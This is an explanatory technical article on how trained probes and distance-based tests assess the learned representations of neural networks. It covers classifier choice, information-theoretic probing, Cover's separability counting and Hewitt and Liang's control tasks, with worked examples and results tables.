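# Trained Probes and Distance-Based Tests of Learned Representations: How Classifier Choice and Training-Set Size Change the Conclusions

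## What trained probes and distance-based tests measure

The layers of a neural network turn each input into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train on these vectors to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or the truth of a sentence. If the probe predicts well, researchers usually conclude that the network has encoded the property. Distance-based tests compare distances between the vectors without training a classifier. For example, researchers might check whether the vectors of two nouns tend to be closer together than those of a noun and a verb. Both methods are common in research on language models, image models and brain recordings, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same vectors. Conclusions drawn from a probe can also change with the type of classifier and the number of labelled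 training examples.

Both methods have roots in neuroscience. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed comparing brain recordings with computational models through tables of dissimilarities between stimuli, rather than through raw activity, because the models' units do not match the recording channels one to one. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio trained a separate classifier, or probe, at each layer of several image networks and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. By then, neuroscientists had been training decoders on brain activity for more than a decade (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, *Probing artificial neural networks*, 2021).

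### From inputs to vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer revises those vectors. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that attention components use the vectors of the current and earlier tokens, the remaining components use only the vector at their own position, and each adds its result to the vector already there. The word "bank" therefore starts with nearly the same vector in every sentence but ends up with different ones as the layers add information from earlier tokens.

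The encoder is the trained network under study, with its weights frozen. Its representation at a given layer is the set of vectors it produces at that layer. Researchers often call the starting vectors layer 0 and train a separate probe at every layer, as in *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026). To probe for a property of a whole sentence, researchers need one vector per sentence, and they commonly use the last token's vector.

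### Training and scoring a probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the set-up using two functions. The encoder *f* maps an input *x* to an output, and *f*ₗ(*x*) is the vector at layer *l*. The probe *g* maps *f*ₗ(*x*) to a predicted value of the property *z*. A researcher runs inputs with known values of *z* through the encoder, stores the vectors from one layer and fits *g* to the labels without changing the encoder's weights. The researcher then scores *g* on held-out examples. The score depends on the encoder and its training data, and also on *g* and the labelled examples.

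Held-out scoring matters because the vectors often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, while labelled examples may be few. A flat boundary can then separate almost any set of points by label without error. Points that can be separated this way are called linearly separable. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested six datasets at 28 layers each, and a linear classifier reached zero training error in 152 of the 168 combinations, so training accuracy alone could not have distinguished most of the layers.

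In *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*, Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016) recorded magnetic signals from the brains of 20 volunteers as they looked at pictures of animate and inanimate objects. When they tested a classifier on its own training data, it scored above chance even on signals from before the picture appeared. They also recommend holding out every recording of a given object, so that a classifier cannot pass the animacy test by recognising objects it saw in training.

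Four readouts, or rules for turning a vector into a predicted label, recur in this literature. Logistic regression multiplies the vector **h** by a list of learned weights **w**, adds a learned offset *b*, and converts the sum **w**·**h** + *b* into a probability. Its boundary between two classes is flat, so *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats such a probe as a learned direction plus a threshold. Alain and Bengio note that the fitting problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds one or more layers of intermediate units between the vector and the label. Each unit applies a non-linear function, which allows the MLP's boundaries to bend or curve. More units give it more capacity, meaning that it can fit a wider range of labellings, including arbitrary ones.

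Nearest neighbour and nearest class mean have no weights to optimise. The documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used software library, describes nearest neighbour as storing the training examples and labelling a new point by majority vote among the closest ones. Nearest class mean stores only the average vector of each class and assigns a new point to the class with the nearest average. For two classes, this also produces a flat boundary, halfway between the averages, but its direction depends only on those averages. Both methods need labelled examples, so training-set size matters for them too.

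### The basic distance-based question

The simplest distance-based test correlates two measurements for every pair of items, without predicting anything. The first is the distance between the items' vectors, and the second is a label difference, which is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they do not. A positive correlation means that items with the same label tend to lie closer together than items with different labels. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) extends the idea to labels and models of any kind by correlating tables of similarities.

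Belinkov counts this distance-based test among the methods that avoid some of the doubts about what a probe has learned, because the test fits nothing to the labels. It assumes instead that plain distance is the right measure, though a perfectly reliable distinction can still produce only small distances. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the table of distances as showing which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it plays down.

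### Present, easy to read out, used

Researchers who report that an encoder "represents" a property may mean any of three things. The property may be present in the vectors, meaning that some function, however complicated, could recover it. It may be easy to extract, meaning that a simple function can learn to recover it from a modest number of examples. Or the encoder may use the property to compute its output. Ivanova and colleagues argue that these are separate research goals that need different experimental designs: an unrestricted decoder to test whether the property is present, a restricted decoder to test whether it is easy to extract, and an intervention on the network to test whether it is used.

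Saying that a representation contains information about a property is a weak claim. Alain and Bengio print a photograph of a lion beside the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes hold at least as much information, but only the photograph would help a person on the savannah in time. The 2019 essay *Designing and Interpreting Probes* makes the same point by noting that a camera hasn't learned image classification just because a neural network can label its pictures. A good probe score may not even show that the property is present, since the probe may rely on a correlate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech.

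Information can become easier to read out of a representation even when the amount of information stays the same or falls. In ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, Alain and Bengio's linear probes misclassified 99% of validation images at the input, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. Later layers cannot contain more information about the image than the pixels do, so the improvement must come from a change in the information's form. Any such claim depends on the probe and the dataset, so "decodable" is best reserved for what a stated probe, trained on a stated amount of data, can predict from the representation on new examples. Linear probes are often used to test whether information is easy to read out, on the theory that later parts of the network could compute the same weighted sum. Ivanova and colleagues object that most real layers are non-linear, so a linear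 probe may understate what the next layer can extract.

Philosophers make a similar distinction. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing* (Harding, 2023) holds that a pattern of activity represents a property only if it carries information about that property and the system uses that information for its task. A probe's score is evidence only about the first requirement. To test the second, researchers change the vectors and observe the output.

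Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both linear probes and vector replacement on a vision transformer they had trained to count black shapes in synthetic images. They copied vectors from a run on one image into a run on another and checked whether the count changed. In the final layers, the probes read the count from the vectors at object positions with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those vectors did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate at the same positions, but replacing the vectors did change the answer. They tentatively suggest that a separate summary vector determines the final count and has already taken in the information it needs by the last layers. The study covers a single small network on an artificial task, but it shows that probe accuracy can be high where replacing the vectors has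 no effect and much lower where replacing them changes the output.

In language models, too, what a probe can decode differs from what determines the model's answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports trials in which a model answered wrongly but a probe on its final layer recovered the right answer 74% of the time. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the vectors of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct (2024) into thousands of component features. They ranked the features first by alignment with a truth probe and then by how strongly each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. Removing features on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly on the probe's list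 but were missing from the model's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe's direction therefore overlapped with what drives the answer, but most of the features it weighted heavily were not among those with the most influence on the answer.

### Two examples with four points

Even if we ignore whether a model uses the information in its representations, the result can depend on whether we choose a trained probe or a distance-based test. Two representations small enough to check by hand show why.

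In example (a), the four vectors are (1, 10), (1, −10), (−1, 10) and (−1, −10), and the label is the sign of the first coordinate. A linear probe classifies all four correctly by putting all its weight on the first coordinate. Both same-label pairs are 20 apart. Of the four pairs with different labels, two are only 2 apart and two are about 20.1 apart. Over the six pairs, the correlation between distance and label difference is about −0.50, so items with the same label are on average farther apart than items with different labels.

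Repeating each point raises the correlation, because copies of a point share a label and are at distance zero from each other. The correlation becomes positive at six copies and levels off at about 0.05 as the number of copies grows. It stays low because the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the label, accounts for nearly all of the distance. Dividing that coordinate by ten changes the correlation for the original six pairs from −0.50 to +0.50 but does not change the linear probe's accuracy.

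Nearest class mean also succeeds here, with class averages at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but only if the sample is balanced. If 52% of the items in one class sit at the top instead of 50%, its average shifts enough for the rule to misclassify half of all items. Unlike a rule that relies on raw averages, logistic regression can learn to discount the second coordinate.

Example (b) uses the points (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), each labelled by the sign of the product of its coordinates. Points in opposite corners share a label, so both class means are at (0, 0) and nearest class mean cannot separate the classes. Logistic regression also fails, because by symmetry its loss is lowest when every weight is zero, which gives each point a probability of one half. A line that cuts off one corner would classify three of the four points correctly, but logistic regression minimises its loss rather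 than the number of errors. An MLP with two intermediate units can separate the classes, since the absolute value of the sum of the coordinates is 2 for one class and 0 for the other.

The accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier depends on the sample. With only the four points, it is always wrong, because each point's closest neighbours have the other label. If the sample has many copies of each point with a little random noise added, the closest neighbour is almost always another copy of the same point, so the classifier is almost always right.

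| Readout or test | (a) Sign of first coordinate, points (±1, ±10) | (b) Sign of product, points (±1, ±1) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | perfect | chance |
| Nearest class mean, balanced sample | perfect | chance |
| Small MLP | perfect | perfect |
| Nearest neighbour, many slightly noisy copies | near perfect | near perfect |
| Distance–label correlation, four points | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Distance–label correlation, many copies | 0.05 | 0.28 |

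With many copies, logistic regression ranks (a) above (b), and the distance correlation gives the opposite order. Both rankings are valid because the methods are sensitive to different kinds of structure. Logistic regression can detect a direction along which the classes differ, even if the difference is small relative to the other variation in the vectors. The distance correlation reflects how much of the overall spread is associated with the label, and nearest neighbour requires only that nearby vectors share a label.

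On real representations, the choice of classifier sometimes matters little. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the vectors of language models released between 2019 and 2024 to predict whether answers to trivia-style questions were correct. They scored each classifier by AUC, the chance that a correct answer outranks an incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing. In nine models, nearest neighbour, class means and several other geometric rules came within 0.02 of logistic regression. Cho and colleagues attribute the near-tie to a simple shift between the two class averages, which all these rules can detect. However, they ran that comparison after projecting the vectors into a space of two to eight dimensions, which they had chosen using the labels. On the original vectors, the difference between class averages scored 0.72 to 0.91, and the projection added 0.06 on average.

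Stepurko and Laulainen (2026), in *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, studied two networks trained to predict energies and forces in crystals. They call a property decodable if a trained probe predicts it and "geometrically organised" if neighbouring vectors already share it. Across nine properties and both networks, nearest neighbour scored within 0.06 of a much more flexible probe built from decision trees in 17 of 18 cases. The exception was the symmetry class of the crystal in one network, where the tree-based probe scored 0.23 higher. But when an algorithm clustered the vectors without seeing the labels, the clusters barely matched the properties, and agreement never exceeded 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Crystals with similar properties were near one another but did not form separate groups, so a test that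 looked only for clusters would have missed information that nearest neighbour recovers.

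## What theory says a probe's accuracy can show

Information theory defines exactly what it means for a representation X to contain information about a property. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the property's label Y. A label with two equally common values has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with 16 equally common values has 4 bits. H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. The mutual information I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) is how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y on average.

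A probe's held-out accuracy sets a minimum for the mutual information between the representation and the label. Suppose that two labels are equally common and a probe predicts the right one for 90% of new examples. Knowing the probe's prediction leaves at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label, so the representation must carry at least 0.53 of the available 1 bit. A probe at chance sets the minimum at zero, but the representation could still hold all the information about the label in a form the probe could not use. Low accuracy alone therefore does not show that the information is absent.

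### An encoder cannot add information

A sentence's representation R(X) can't contain more information about a label Y than the sentence X itself, because the encoder computes R(X) from X alone. This is the data processing inequality, I(Y; R(X)) ≤ I(Y; X). Anyone who has the sentence can run the encoder and then work out whatever the representation would let them work out about the label.

If the encoder never gives two different inputs the same representation, the two sides are equal. In that case an inverse function R⁻¹ can recover the sentence from its representation, and the inequality applies to this second step as well:

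I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; R(X)) ≥ I(Y; R⁻¹(R(X))) = I(Y; X).

The first and last quantities are equal, so the middle one must equal them too. The representation therefore holds exactly as much information about the label as the raw sentence does, whatever the label is.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this argument to BERT, a language model from 2018. They assumed that BERT never produces the same vector for two words in different contexts. They considered this a mild assumption because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so two vectors are extremely unlikely to match exactly.

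*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a result for another class of models, decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right. If the model's components are smooth enough, two different prompts have different last-token vectors with probability one. The proof treats the squared distance between the two vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume, and the paper rules out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance is not zero. Random starting weights fall outside that set with probability one, and a finite number of ordinary training steps cannot move them into it. Billions of comparisons on six language models found no two prompts with the same vector. The guarantee can fail if engineers round the numbers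 coarsely or give two vocabulary items identical starting vectors.

The theorem also covers networks with random, untrained weights, so mutual information cannot distinguish a trained encoder from an untrained one. It does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that in a decoder-only model, the vector at each position depends only on the text up to that position. The vector for "love" in "love is blind" is therefore the same whatever follows it, and the equality holds only for the text read so far.

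Information can be fully present in a representation even if no ordinary probe can extract it. Nikolaou and colleagues recover a prompt from the vectors at one layer, one token at a time. At each position, they run the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed vector. This method needs the encoder's own weights, whereas a probe has only the vectors and some labels.

### Should researchers use the best probe they can find?

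Pimentel and colleagues argue that the natural goal of probing is to estimate mutual information, so researchers should use the best-performing probe available, however complex. They reason from the probe's log loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. This loss is never lower than H(Y | R), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the representation is known. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. Subtracting the loss from H(Y) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound.

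A figure in bits means little without a comparison, so they also measured the gain over a baseline representation. Their main baseline was fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. They predicted parts of speech in eleven languages, training 50 MLPs for each estimate and keeping the best one. In English, the labels had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The probe left 0.23 bits unexplained with multilingual BERT's vectors and 0.39 with fastText's, a gain of 0.16 bits. BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. It beat fastText in all eleven at predicting the grammatical relation between two words, but the gain never exceeded about 12% of the entropy.

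In Turkish, probing left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about part of speech with BERT vectors and 0.23 bits with fastText vectors. BERT vectors cannot truly contain less information about part of speech than fastText vectors, since a function could identify the word from its BERT vector and then look up its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the wrong ordering to the finite training set. That explanation is sound, but it weakens the case for relying on the best probe, because even the best of 50 MLPs, trained on about 38,000 Turkish words, did not estimate the mutual information accurately enough to rank the two representations correctly.

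They also conclude, more radically, that a perfect probe would give us information about language but none about the representation. It would measure how much information a sentence contains about its words' parts of speech, which is the same for every encoder that loses no information. On this view, there is no difference between a representation encoding a property and a probe learning the task.

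Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction by rearranging the same equation:

probe's loss = H(Y) − I(Y; R) + KL divergence.

A low loss can come from a representation rich in information or from a probe that closely matches the true probabilities. Encoders that lose no information all have the same H(Y) and I(Y; R) in the equation, so any difference between their probe losses must come from the KL term. Comparing two such encoders therefore shows only how closely the probe matched the true probabilities with each one, which depends on how easily it could extract the information.

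Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is a legitimate goal, and they urge others to define it properly. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because they address two of the goals that Ivanova and colleagues distinguish. However, measuring how much information is present is the wrong way to find out what an encoder has done to its input, because the encoder cannot increase that amount.

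### Information that a given probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a permitted family of predictors, which they call V. For a probing study, V might contain every logistic regression or every MLP of a certain size. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss that any member of V can achieve when it predicts Y from X. H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without X. The usable information is the difference:

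I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

The family V must include predictors that ignore X, so the difference is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

When the four points (±1, ±1) from the first section are labelled by the sign of the product of their coordinates, the label has an entropy of 1 bit. Logistic regression does no better than chance on these points, so the usable information for that family is 0 bits. For MLPs with two intermediate units, it is 1 bit. If an encoder replaces the two coordinates with their product, it discards some information, because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both become 1, but the usable information for logistic regression rises from 0 bits to 1.

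Processing can therefore create usable information, although it cannot create mutual information. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encrypted messages. Someone with unlimited computing power could learn as much about any label from an encrypted message as from the plain text, but a language classifier could extract almost nothing until someone decrypted it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) adds a conditional version, which measures the information in one representation that V can use beyond what another variable already supplies. This corresponds to the gain over a baseline when the choice of probes is restricted.

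Usable information measures how easily a property can be read out of a representation, but its value depends on the family of probes as well as the representation. A researcher who reports it for linear probes therefore has to explain why linear probes are the relevant family.

The definition also assumes unlimited labelled examples for finding the best member of V. With a finite sample, we can only estimate the result. Xu and colleagues prove that, for families that never assign extreme probabilities, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes about four times as many examples. Their bound is looser for families that can fit random labels well.

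### Information after a given number of examples

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, define a measure that depends on the number of labelled examples. They object that restricting probes to linear ones seems arbitrary, and propose limiting the information about the task available to the probe instead. Their measure, Bayesian mutual information, assumes an idealised learner that starts with a prior over the probe's weights and updates it on N labelled examples. The measure is the learner's loss on new data without the representation minus its loss with it.

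Pimentel and Cotterell choose the prior so that the measure is zero before the learner has seen any examples. Under some technical conditions, the measure approaches the usable information for the learner's probe family as the number of examples, N, grows. If the family includes the true probabilities, this limit equals the ordinary mutual information.

In between, the measure can be negative. Take two independent fair coins and a learner who believes, before seeing any data, that they match two-thirds of the time. The learner's average loss in predicting the first coin is 1 bit if it hasn't seen the second. After seeing the second coin, the learner bets on a match, and its average loss rises to about 1.085 bits. The measure is therefore about −0.085 bits, because the learner draws a false conclusion from the second coin.

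Real representations produced the same effect. Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on samples ranging from a single example to a whole annotated corpus in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. When the probes predicted English grammatical relations from little data, the vectors of BERT and two of its relatives gave negative information, while fastText's gave positive information. They attribute this to overfitting, since a learner with weak prior beliefs can easily find misleading patterns in a high-dimensional vector. But with plenty of English data, ALBERT, one of BERT's relatives, gave the most information. Random vectors, fixed for each word, slowly approached fastText's level. This agrees with the theory, because both kinds of vector identify the word and differ only in how easily a probe can use them.

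The full Bayesian calculation was intractable for MLPs, so Pimentel and Cotterell used the single best-fitting set of weights, with a standard penalty on large weights in place of the prior. Their score is essentially how much better an ordinary MLP probe predicts the labels after training on N examples than the label frequencies alone do. Description length, a related score, is the sum of the prediction losses as the training set grows.

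### Four sources of a probe's error

All of these quantities deal with different parts of the same error. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet split a classifier's excess error into three parts: the limits of the family, the limits of the sample and the imperfections of the optimiser. A probe needs a fourth part, because it works from a representation and not from the original input. Write:

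- E(X) for the lowest error that any function of the raw input can achieve
- E(R) for the lowest error that any function of the representation can achieve
- E(F) for the lowest error within the probe family F
- E(n) for the error on new data of the family member that best fits the n training examples
- E(probe) for the error on new data of the probe that the optimiser actually returns

The probe's excess error is then

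E(probe) − E(X) = [E(R) − E(X)] + [E(F) − E(R)] + [E(n) − E(F)] + [E(probe) − E(n)].

| Part of the error | Larger probe family | More labelled examples | More exact optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| E(R) − E(X): what the representation lacks | no change | no change | no change |
| E(F) − E(R): what the family cannot express | falls or stays the same | no change | no change |
| E(n) − E(F): what too few examples leave unlearned | usually rises | falls | no change |
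| E(probe) − E(n): what the optimiser misses | can go either way | can go either way | usually shrinks |

A larger family here means one that contains the smaller one, such as an MLP with extra units. Neither logistic regression nor nearest neighbour contains the other, so replacing one with the other can raise or lower any of the last three parts.

Only the first part depends on the representation's total information, and changing the probe does not affect it. If the encoder loses no information, this part is zero, so all of the excess error comes from the other three.

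The third part depends on the number of weights and examples. For linear families, Bottou and Bousquet give a basic upper bound proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of weights and n is the number of examples. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 examples halves the bound, and doubling the length of the vectors raises it by about 41%. They add that this bound is often pessimistic.

Researchers can usually make the fourth part of the error small. Most probing studies run out of labels before computing time, and logistic regression has no local minima worse than the global one. MLPs may have such minima. Zhu and Rudzicz tried more than 10,000 probe settings on part-of-speech tasks in English, French and Spanish. They found that stopping before about 24,000 training steps could harm the probes, while training for much longer made little difference. Stopping early can also help a probe that would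 otherwise overfit, in which case this part of the error is negative.

Because a single accuracy score reflects only the total, two encoders can swap ranks when the sample size changes, even with the same type of probe. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, trained linear probes for 169 image encoders on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. With all the labels, an encoder trained by the SwAV method reached 76% accuracy and one trained by the MSN method reached 74%. With three labelled images per category, SwAV's accuracy fell to 37% and MSN's to 63%. SwAV's vectors were closer to being linearly separable, but a probe needed far more examples to find the boundaries between categories.

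Dubois and colleagues split the error differently, with one part for the finite data used to train the encoder. Their split also separates what a linear probe cannot express from what it fails to learn. They estimated the first from the probe's error on its own training images, and the second by comparing that error with the error on images used to train the encoder but not the probe. In the best encoders published until about 2019, the main problem was that the classes were not linearly separable. Since then, it has been the shortage of training examples for the probe.

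Changing the probe family can also reverse the ranking of representations, but it does not always do so. Belinkov reports that a few studies found higher scores with more complex probes but the same ranking.

### Why training accuracy can be uninformative

Training error was a reasonable guide for Dubois and colleagues because their examples far outnumbered the dimensions of their vectors. Many probing studies have more dimensions than examples, and a classical counting result applies to them. Thomas Cover set it out in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), which credits the count itself to earlier mathematicians, and published it in a journal in 1965.

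The result concerns N points in D dimensions. It assumes that they are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on up to D dimensions. There are 2^N ways to give each point one of two labels. The number that a flat boundary can separate without error is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, D)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This version allows the boundary an offset, as logistic regression does. Cover's basic formula requires the boundary to pass through the origin, and its sum has one term fewer.

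Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the existing points remains separable when the new point is given at least one of the two labels. Both labels work if some separating boundary can pass through the new point, since a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so the number of labellings for which both labels work equals the number of separable labellings of the existing points in one fewer dimension. Repeating this step gives the sum.

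If N is at most D + 1, the sum includes every possible term and equals 2^N, so a flat boundary can separate every labelling. For example, all eight labellings of three points in a plane are separable. Four points have 16 labellings, and by the formula 14 of them are separable. If the four points are the corners of a square, the other two labellings give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the other pair, as in the product example above.

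With 1,000 labelled examples and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a common length in language models, a linear probe can fit all 2^1000 labellings perfectly, including one made by tossing coins. Requiring the probe to output exactly +1 or −1 for each example creates 1,000 equations in 4,097 unknowns (4,096 weights and a bias), which always have a solution when the points are in general position. If we estimated usable information from the training fit of an unrestricted logistic regression, we would therefore credit even coin-toss labels with a full bit per example.

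The limit lies well above 4,097 examples. Exactly half of all labellings are separable at 2(D + 1) examples, which is 8,194 here. The share falls abruptly around that number, from more than 99.99% at 7,800 examples to less than 0.01% at 8,600.

Real vectors can violate the assumption of general position. If they occupy only 300 of the 4,096 dimensions, the probe's capacity to fit labels depends on those 300. If identical vectors have different labels, a perfect fit is impossible. This happens when the same word is a noun in one sentence and a verb in another, and the probe reads layer 0 of a model that gives each word a fixed starting vector.

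Fitting the training set perfectly does not by itself make a probe accurate on new examples. The 1,000 equations leave 3,097 degrees of freedom, so many different boundaries fit the training set perfectly but disagree elsewhere. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if these boundaries can give it different labels. When N is no greater than D, every new point in general position is ambiguous. Cover also calculates the probability that a new point is ambiguous when every labelling that a flat boundary can separate is equally likely. This probability falls slowly as examples are added. In high dimensions, the formula implies that it is still about one in nine with ten examples per dimension.

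With coin-toss labels, a probe trained on the 1,000 examples would score 100% on them and about 50% on new ones. With real labels, it might also score 100% on the training examples, but its accuracy on new ones could be 55%, 75% or 95%. Cover's analysis leaves out that members of a class tend to cluster together and that training methods tend to place the boundary midway between the classes. In practice, both tendencies improve accuracy on new examples, but they don't affect whether a perfect fit exists.

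Held-out accuracy therefore provides evidence that training accuracy does not. If two labels are equally common, guessing on 1,000 new examples would score about 50%, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so a probe's score of 80% is very unlikely to be luck. There must be some relationship between the vectors and the labels that holds in both the training and the test data. But that relationship may only reflect which word each vector represents. A probe that has learned a label for "love" can repeat it whenever "love" appears in the test set, even if the label was assigned at random. Selectivity is meant to account for this by subtracting accuracy on arbitrary labels, fixed for each word, from accuracy on the real labels.

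## Control experiments with random labels and untrained models

Most words in a test set also occur in the training set, so a part-of-speech probe can do well by recognising words and recalling their usual tags. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed directly measuring a probe's capacity to memorise words, by training it on labels that no encoder could have learned.

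### Building the control task

Their data came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The control task keeps the text and the vectors but replaces the tags:

1. List every distinct word, or word type. "Ran" is one type, however often it occurs.
2. For each type, draw one of the 45 tags at random, independently of the other types. Hewitt and Liang drew tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so that common tags stayed common.
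3. Give every occurrence of a word its type's tag, whatever the context. In their example, "ran" gets tag 10 in both "The cat ran quickly" and "The dog ran after".
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors with the new labels, and score it on held-out text.
5. Subtract this control accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags to get the selectivity.

The encoder can't have learned random labels during its own training, so a probe can learn them only by memorising. Its highest expected accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in the training text, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

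### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang applied the method to ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers. On the first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP's extra capacity added 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the arbitrary ones. This shows that the MLP had the capacity to memorise on that scale, but doesn't prove that it reached 97.3% on the real task by memorising.

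Hewitt and Liang also looked at the errors of ten probes of each kind. The MLPs often tagged singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Operations" in a company's name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLPs detected signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately and combined them, which a linear probe is less able to do. If so, the MLPs had learned a distinction that the encoder had not.

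However, selectivity alone isn't enough to decide which probe to use. In a second task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control task attached each word type at random to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. The MLP scored 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity was negative, but it was 3.3 points better on the real task. Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about syntax, in which case an MLP could be the better choice despite its lower selectivity.

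Several limits on the tagging MLP raised its selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised it from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered real accuracy by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than thousands of separate word labels, but on the dependency task it greatly reduced real accuracy. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised selectivity at some strengths. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably raise selectivity. At a rate of 0.4, the tagging MLP's selectivity fell slightly, to 4.1. Stopping training early made little difference to tagging.

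A probe's ability to memorise random labels depends on more than its number of weights. A linear probe that first compresses each vector to 10 numbers has about as many weights as an MLP with 10 hidden units, but it scored 64.0% on the control task while the MLP scored 80.6%. The non-linear step itself therefore made memorising easier.

Selectivity also changed the ranking of ELMo's layers. The table gives part-of-speech tagging results, including those for an untrained recurrent network that takes ELMo's word vectors as input.

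| Representation | Linear probe, accuracy | Linear probe, selectivity | MLP, accuracy | MLP, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Layer 1 has higher accuracy, but layer 2 has higher selectivity. A probe can identify words more easily from layer 1 because it is closer to the input, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that this may explain its slightly higher accuracy. The essay *Designing and Interpreting Probes* adds that the result only reopens the question of which layer represents parts of speech better. This caution is right, because a layer that discarded word identity but kept its grammatical information unchanged would become more selective without representing parts of speech any better.

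### Selectivity and information gain

Hewitt and Liang keep the representation and randomise the labels. Pimentel and colleagues, who measure information gained over a baseline, keep the labels and replace the representation. Zhu and Rudzicz compared the two controls by expressing both as differences in log loss. Using their breakdown of a probe's loss, and writing C for the control label, the selectivity version is:

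control loss − real loss = [H(C) − I(C; R)] − [H(Y) − I(Y; R)] + KL(control) − KL(real).

As with the plain loss, encoders that lose no information differ only in the KL terms. For these encoders, selectivity in bits measures how much closer the probe comes to the true probabilities on real labels than on arbitrary ones, and so how much easier the real labels are to learn.

The information-gain criterion has an error of the same form, so Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that the two controls are equivalent if the randomisation is good. Their derivation assumes that control labels are independent of the representation. Labels fixed by word type violate this assumption, because the word can be identified from most representations. This mistake does not affect the choice between probes for one representation, because I(C; R) is then the same for every probe.

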